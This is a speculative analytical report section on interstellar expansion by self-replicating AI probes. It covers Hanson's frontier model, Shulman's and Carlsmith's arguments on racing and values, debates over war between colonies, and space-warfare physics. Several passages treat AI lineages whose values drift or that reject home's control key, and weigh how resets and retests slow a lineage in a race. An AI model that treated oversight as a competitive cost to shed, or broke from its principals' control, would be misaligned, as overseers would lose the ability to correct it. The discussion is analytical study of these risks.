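Home could send a first wave of probes below top speed, so that if it changed its mind, a faster wave with better goals could overtake it. The next table, calculated for this report, assumes that the second wave leaves 1,000 years after the first, at 0.9c. The last column uses a rule from *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe (2026)* that the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of its probes' speed.

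| First wave's speed | A radio order sent in year 1,000 catches it in year | The second wave catches it in year | Distance from home at that point (light-years) | Reachable volume, compared with light speed, if no second wave follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1,111 | 1,125 | 113 | 0.1% |
| 0.5c | 2,000 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 12.5% |
| 0.8c | 5,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 | 51% |

A radio order always arrives before the second wave does, so overtaking the first wave helps only if it no longer obeys orders. Sending a slow first wave to keep options open would also sacrifice most of the reachable volume if the second wave never left, because probes at half the speed of light could reach only one eighth of the volume in reach at light speed. Waiting 1,000 years and then launching at full speed would give up almost nothing. The main argument for an early, slow wave is that some colonies would survive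 if disaster struck home during the period of reflection.

A second wave would also reach the nearest stars too late. If the first wave travelled at 0.5c, colonies with the old goals would already hold everything within 1,125 light-years, and newcomers could change that only by persuasion or force.

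## Competition and force between separated lineages

A lineage that has broken with the others can still control copying among its own members. But it now has rivals, and Bostrom argues that a power with rivals can't restrain evolution for long.

He imagines a power that taxes the variants that multiply best and subsidises the kinds of mind it values. Both policies reduce its output. A rival that cares only about output pulls ahead, and the restrained power must eventually drop its policies or shrink. The selection it suppressed among its own members then occurs between powers. A power that sees this coming might give up its policies before any rival overtakes it.

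The master design has similar drawbacks. Quotas leave factories idle, testing delays new versions, and regular retirement throws away much of what instances have learned.

Bostrom distinguishes between a power losing what it already has and a power keeping what it has while its rivals take the rest of the universe. He counts the second as a disaster too, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to other uses.

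Between stars, competition and force become separate contests. If an economy's energy use started at humanity's present level and grew by 1% a year, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 3,100 years. From then on, a more productive lineage can outgrow its neighbour only by acquiring more stars, either by racing for unclaimed ones or by taking its neighbour's by force.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

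*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) presents the best-known model of the race. Space in the model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, and Hanson leaves out the cost of defending it. He assumes that technology no longer changes, that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to take effect.

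Each colony chooses how long to grow, how far to send its seeds, and how fast and sturdy to make them. The expected number of seeds that arrive safely is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch after paying for the launch site, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If a colony grows for s years and its seeds travel a distance x at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years. The colonies at the very front are those with the highest x/T among all strategies for which G is at least 1.

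For example, suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives. A colony can launch 10 seeds after 100 years or 100 seeds after 200 years. Patient colonies wait 200 years and establish ten daughter colonies each, while hasty ones launch after 100 years and establish one. After 10,000 years, the patient line has advanced about 450 light-years and the hasty line about 830. A line that launched after only 90 years would have about eight seeds per colony, of which fewer than one would survive on average, so the line would die out.

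Hanson's first result is that, at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. If more survived, some descendants could launch fewer, faster seeds and become the new frontier. Frontier colonies would also devote many resources to making seeds sturdy. If the risk per light-year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as good at penetrating the dust between stars would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

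In Hanson's model, most colonies eventually fall behind through bad luck. He assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building something that lasts. He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted to explain why astronomers see many unused resources and no aliens, and his model allows that a colonization wave passed by long ago.

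Hanson lists several omissions, including property rights, other coordination between colonies, and slower waves of colonists with different values. A slower wave could live on what the first one left. But if both start from the same place and the second moves at less than 79% of the first one's speed, it will have reached less than half the volume that the first has.

### What a short delay costs

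The model implies that selection at the frontier removes any rule that slows expansion. How quickly that happens depends on how much time the rule takes. For an estimate made for this report, two lineages start with equal halves of a frontier 100 light-years from home and expand through a flat, evenly filled galaxy. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The faster lineage sends probes slantwise, just ahead of the slower one's frontier, and claims the stars in its path. At each of the two borders, the slower lineage loses an angle (in radians) of

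√((v₁/v₂)² − 1) × ln(D/100)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the faster and slower frontiers and D is the distance from home in light-years. The table uses Barlow's probes, which need 11,000 years for each generation of travel and building.

| Extra time the rule adds to each generation | Increase in the length of a generation | Slower lineage's share of the frontier at 50,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
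| 1 year | 0.01% | 47% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 42% |
| 100 years | 0.9% | 23% |
| 200 years | 1.8% | 12% |
| 1,000 years | 9% | None; surrounded at about 3,700 light-years |

In the 200-year row, a colony asks its parent colony 100 light-years away and waits for the reply before building. This delay adds less than 2% to the time needed to cross the galaxy, but a lineage that accepts it loses about three quarters of its share of the frontier when competing with a rival that doesn't ask.

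Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups of one species race for the universe under transparent conditions, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. He also finds it effective to expand slowly nearby first to gather resources for a fast expansion later. A lineage that broke away early, with one star's resources, would therefore start at a disadvantage against a home that held many stars.

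### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012 Shulman answered Hanson with a thought experiment about two civilizations that start close together. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can expand in the same way and start creating happy lives once the most distant reachable galaxies have been settled.

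The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after colonization. A probe already needs perhaps many exabytes of memory for its AI, star maps and technical knowledge, and Shulman guessed that the instructions might add one part in a billion to that. Since memory is a small part of a probe's mass, travel might slow by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years.

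The expansion of space puts all but a finite region out of reach, so the race would end before a speed lead of one part in a trillion mattered. By the formula above, which ignores that expansion, such a lead would move each border by less than two thousandths of a degree over 10 billion light-years. If the reachable region were infinite, the same lead would be fatal to the Locusts' rivals. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would get a trillion light-years ahead and surround them.

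Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, whenever the gain in territory was worth it. They would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled, and could cut back well before reaching them.

Hanson replied in the comments that this works if the patient side controls a large part of the initial frontier, competes as aggressively as everyone else, and uses its oases only after those oases have fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Hanson also pointed to a later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which discusses when to stop racing.

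Shulman's answer is convincing about the resources needed to store a goal, but a lineage must also keep its AIs faithful to that goal. Forethought's methods, such as frequent resets and retests, take time. If they added 100 years to each generation of Barlow's probes, the lineage's share of the galactic frontier would fall from 50% to 23%. To avoid this delay, the lineage would need to run the checks while the probes were in flight or the factories were being built.

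Under Shulman's plan, the rules on copying would therefore have two phases. At the frontier, a colony would copy as fast as an unrestrained rival. Quotas and slow approval would begin only once no unclaimed star remained within reach, which each colony could judge for itself. The first phase is the dangerous one, because a colony whose values changed during it could expand as fast as its faithful neighbours and then never adopt the restrictions.

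### When the rival likes the race

Shulman's argument is an example of the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from Paul Christiano that Carlsmith (2025) uses in the talk *Can goodness compete?*. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how they use those resources. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants happy lives would fight and expand in the same way.

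Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone burns resources in a race they would all prefer to run more slowly. Coordination could solve this, and Bostrom lists avoiding such a race among the advantages of a singleton. In the second, one side values growth and consumption for their own sake. Two paperclip makers might agree not to burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, but a locust-like rival would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

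In the estimate above, a 1% lead would cut an equal rival's share of the galactic frontier from half to about 22%. The possible lead shrinks near the speed of light, so a lineage whose frontier already moves at 0.99c can't fall more than about 1% behind anyone.

Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values might be a handicap. Some agents won't lie or steal, some have vulnerable people to protect, and some spend resources on preventing their own values from drifting while their rivals don't care what their successors value. A lineage that keeps its masters synchronized and retests its interpreters spends resources this way, unlike one that lets its masters change freely.

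The usual remedy is to prevent locust-like agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, since it could require limits on reproduction, settlement and technical progress, and might end in tyranny or stagnation. He is unsure that a locust world would be worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be very intelligent and might be conscious. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be bad enough that the best futures would need considerable restraint.

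A lineage with dangerous values is easiest to stop before departure, when an authority at home can refuse to launch the probe. Once the lineage exists light-years away, somebody would have to fight it.

### Would separated colonies fight?

Torres, in a 2018 Nautilus essay, expects colonies on different worlds to come into conflict. They would diverge through natural selection and, much faster, by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their politics and religions would diverge as well. In time they might not understand one another's intentions, or even believe that the others were conscious.

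The security dilemma, a concept from international relations, describes how two peaceful parties can end up at war. If one can't tell whether its neighbour's defences are part of a plan of attack, it arms in response, and the neighbour sees that as a threat in turn. Within a country, a government with a monopoly on force stops this escalation. Torres argues that no government could do so between stars. A signal to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light about 80, so a police force would arrive too late to be useful.

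Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. With billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against. New weapons have often outpaced defences, and one period of weakness could be fatal. A colony might therefore attack a neighbour it had no quarrel with to remove a future danger. Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, agrees, calling pre-emptive strikes "nigh-guaranteed".

Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects nearly every step of Torres's argument. He argues that war comes from evolved drives such as aggression, territoriality and loyalty to kin, which artificial minds would leave behind. He also argues that the delays are less severe than Torres claims. Delays between nearby stars are years or decades, which he compares to those in ancient empires, especially if people live longer. He expects the consequences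 Torres fears only with delays of millennia or more.

Cirkovic argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate forces. Plunder wouldn't be worthwhile, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Even if settlers held 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would still be available. He also dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy.

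The argument about evolved drives is the weakest of these. Mistrust alone can create a security dilemma, so minds without any aggression could still strike first out of caution. Selection also continues when minds become artificial. Cirkovic himself expects an AI that maximises spaceships to defeat one that maximises paperclips, and to fill the universe with its own values.

The arguments about cost are better, and they apply more strongly to lineages with a common ancestor than to Torres's species. Home may still have a copy of the master that left with an expedition, and can study how it reasons. A lineage can also store its master at several stars, so if one were hit in a first strike, the others could still retaliate. Identifying the attacker, a problem Torres raises, is also easier among a few dozen regions than among billions of species.

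Torres and Cirkovic disagree most sharply over whether diversity is the danger. Cirkovic argues that if diversity inevitably leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth, where enemies can reach one another far more easily. He finds that conclusion repugnant, since many of history's worst crimes came from attempts to impose uniformity.

### Aiming at something light-years away

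In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) describes the fighting in more detail, though he warns that he is not a physicist. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each under a civilization that can use its whole galaxy's energy and has nothing left to invent, and considers three kinds of weapon.

Lasers around many stars could all fire at one target, which would get no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Millidge puts their combined power at about 10³⁵ watts. At that power, they would take a few thousandths of a second to deliver enough energy to break the Earth apart. Millidge gives ten microseconds, which is too short. But for a target 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker has to aim using light that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over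 five million years, so the beam would hit anything in a fixed orbit around them. It would almost certainly miss a habitat that had changed course at random.

**Projectiles.** An object at 0.9c needs no explosive, and it can steer towards its target as it approaches. The light from its launch arrives first, which gives the defender up to 278,000 years to prepare. The defender can make it miss, without destroying it, by blinding its sensors and pushing it off course. In an example calculated for this report, the first light the defender sees left the projectile when it was one light-year away. When that light arrives, the projectile is a tenth of a light-year away. If the defender fires a laser immediately, the beam reaches the projectile about three weeks before impact. If the laser burns off enough of one side to push the projectile sideways at 10 metres a second, it misses by about 18,000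 kilometres.

**Invasion ships** have to slow down, so they must carry fuel for braking and send their exhaust towards the defenders, which could spoil a surprise attack. They then have to build an industry from nothing among defenders who already have one. Millidge thinks they would be useful only after a long bombardment, when self-replicating probes might slip into damaged regions and multiply there.

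He concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than its attacker, and that the attacker could expect to lose more in the war than it could gain by conquering the galaxy. Exceptions include an attacker motivated by hatred or ideology, and a young civilization that still keeps everything around fixed stars.

The unsigned critique *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* contains an objection to the lasers. Every beam spreads through diffraction, and the radius of the spot it makes is

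r = 1.22 × λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the transmitter. With infrared light of one micrometre, a transmitter 10,000 kilometres wide would light up a spot about 2.9 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. Millidge expected a spot of a few hundred kilometres from transmitters "thousands of kilometers across". To get one, an attacker would need a transmitter roughly 100 million kilometres wide. The objection is correct, but it doesn't rescue a planet, since a beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over the larger spot would still deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth within minutes.

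The Andromeda case is a poor guide to a dispute between a home authority and its colonies, however. Millidge writes that offence and defence would be much more evenly balanced between neighbouring solar systems, with only a small advantage for the defender. The next table, calculated for this report, applies his physics at different distances.

| | 10 light-years | 1,000 light-years | Andromeda |
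|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the aiming information when a beam hits | 20 years | 2,000 years | 5 million years |
| Possible error if the target changed its speed by 1 km/s | 630 million km | 63 billion km | 17 light-years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c | 1.1 years | 111 years | 278,000 years |
| Radius of the spot from a transmitter 10,000 km wide | 12 km | 1,200 km | 2.9 million km |

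Anything on a predictable orbit is in serious danger from a neighbour. A laser that used the Sun's full output could deliver, in about a week, enough energy to take the Earth apart, and the target would have no warning before the beam arrived.

A moving target is much safer, even at 10 light-years. If it had changed its speed by one kilometre a second, it could be anywhere in a circle 630 million kilometres in radius. A beam covering that circle with a star's whole output would deliver about 300 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. A projectile could still follow the target, but the defender would have at most about a year to respond.

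Safety from a neighbour therefore depends on spreading out and moving, but this puts a lineage at a disadvantage. Millidge notes that fixed collectors around a star gather energy more efficiently than scattered habitats, and that a mind's parts must be close together for it to think fast. A lineage that disperses will think more slowly than one that builds a dense core and accepts the risk of attack. This is the problem Bostrom describes, except that defence rather than restraint holds the lineage back.

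The protected master is easy to hide. Millidge advises keeping cold reserves on obscure orbits, because working industry gives off heat that an enemy can see. A stored master gives off almost no heat, and a small probe could carry one with the tools to rebuild.

Carlsmith is much less sure than Millidge about the whole subject, and is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence. Millidge leaves out espionage and cyber warfare, and assumes that each civilization is largely united and uses error correction everywhere, so that hostile ideas would have little effect. This is a large omission for lineages that used to share updates, because a harmful update or a persuasive argument travels at the speed of light, takes almost no resources to send, and leaves the factories intact. Cirkovic also expects dangerous ideas to spread by signal sooner than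 by fleet.

### What strong defence protects

When a civilization splits, strong defence limits both sides. For example, the region at the flaring star rejected home's key in year 3,400. Home can send a revocation, but if the region ignores it, home has to use force. Beams could wreck the region's mines and any power stations on predictable orbits. This would punish the region but not recover copy authority, which requires replacing the region's master and controlling its factories. For that, home would have to send invasion ships, the least promising of the weapons Millidge considers.

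If the rebels decided that everyone should adopt their master, they would have to invade home and its loyal regions. They would face the same defensive advantage that stops the centre from recovering a rebel region.

If attack had the advantage, home might be able to reconquer the region, but the region might conquer home first. Each would have a reason to strike first, as Torres fears. The winning lineage might eventually restore unity, but its victory would not show that it had kept the founders' goals.

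Neighbouring stars probably lie between these cases. A small defensive advantage can protect one region from another of equal strength, but not necessarily from ten acting together. If a region's neighbours agreed that it had become dangerous, they might therefore overcome it even if home was too far away to do so. Several rebel regions could likewise overcome a loyal one.

Defence also protects only territory that is already held. A rebel colony surrounded by settled stars would keep only its own system, while one at the frontier could go on claiming empty ones. Suppose one of Barlow's 100 Level 1 colonies broke away before launching any probes, then expanded as fast as the others. If the colonies divided the galaxy evenly, its descendants would take about 1% of it, or some four billion stars by Barlow's count. If defence were strong, a later war would be unlikely to reverse this.

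In a talk for 80,000 Hours based on Millidge's essay, Wiblin draws the same conclusion for the whole universe. The first civilization to settle a galaxy will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years largely decides who holds what for the rest of time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, lists the widespread settlement of space among events this century that could have extremely lasting effects. It also names two conditions under which outsiders could no longer disrupt a group's plans: the group dominates everyone, or defence is strong enough to keep a balance of power forever.

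The second condition weakens Bostrom's argument against local control of evolution. He assumed that a more productive lineage would eventually marginalise a restrained one. But where every star has an owner and defence takes few resources, a lineage can outproduce its neighbour without taking anything from it. A restrained lineage could keep its quotas and its protected master indefinitely, though its share would stay at whatever it had won during the race.

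Lineages in that position might also make peace by treaty. Forethought describes treaties that AIs would enforce on both sides, provided each side could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Two lineages could agree, for example, not to send each other unrequested code and to let inspectors live in each other's systems. A strong defence would make the treaty safer to sign, because a lineage that learned of a breach years late would probably still hold its own stars.
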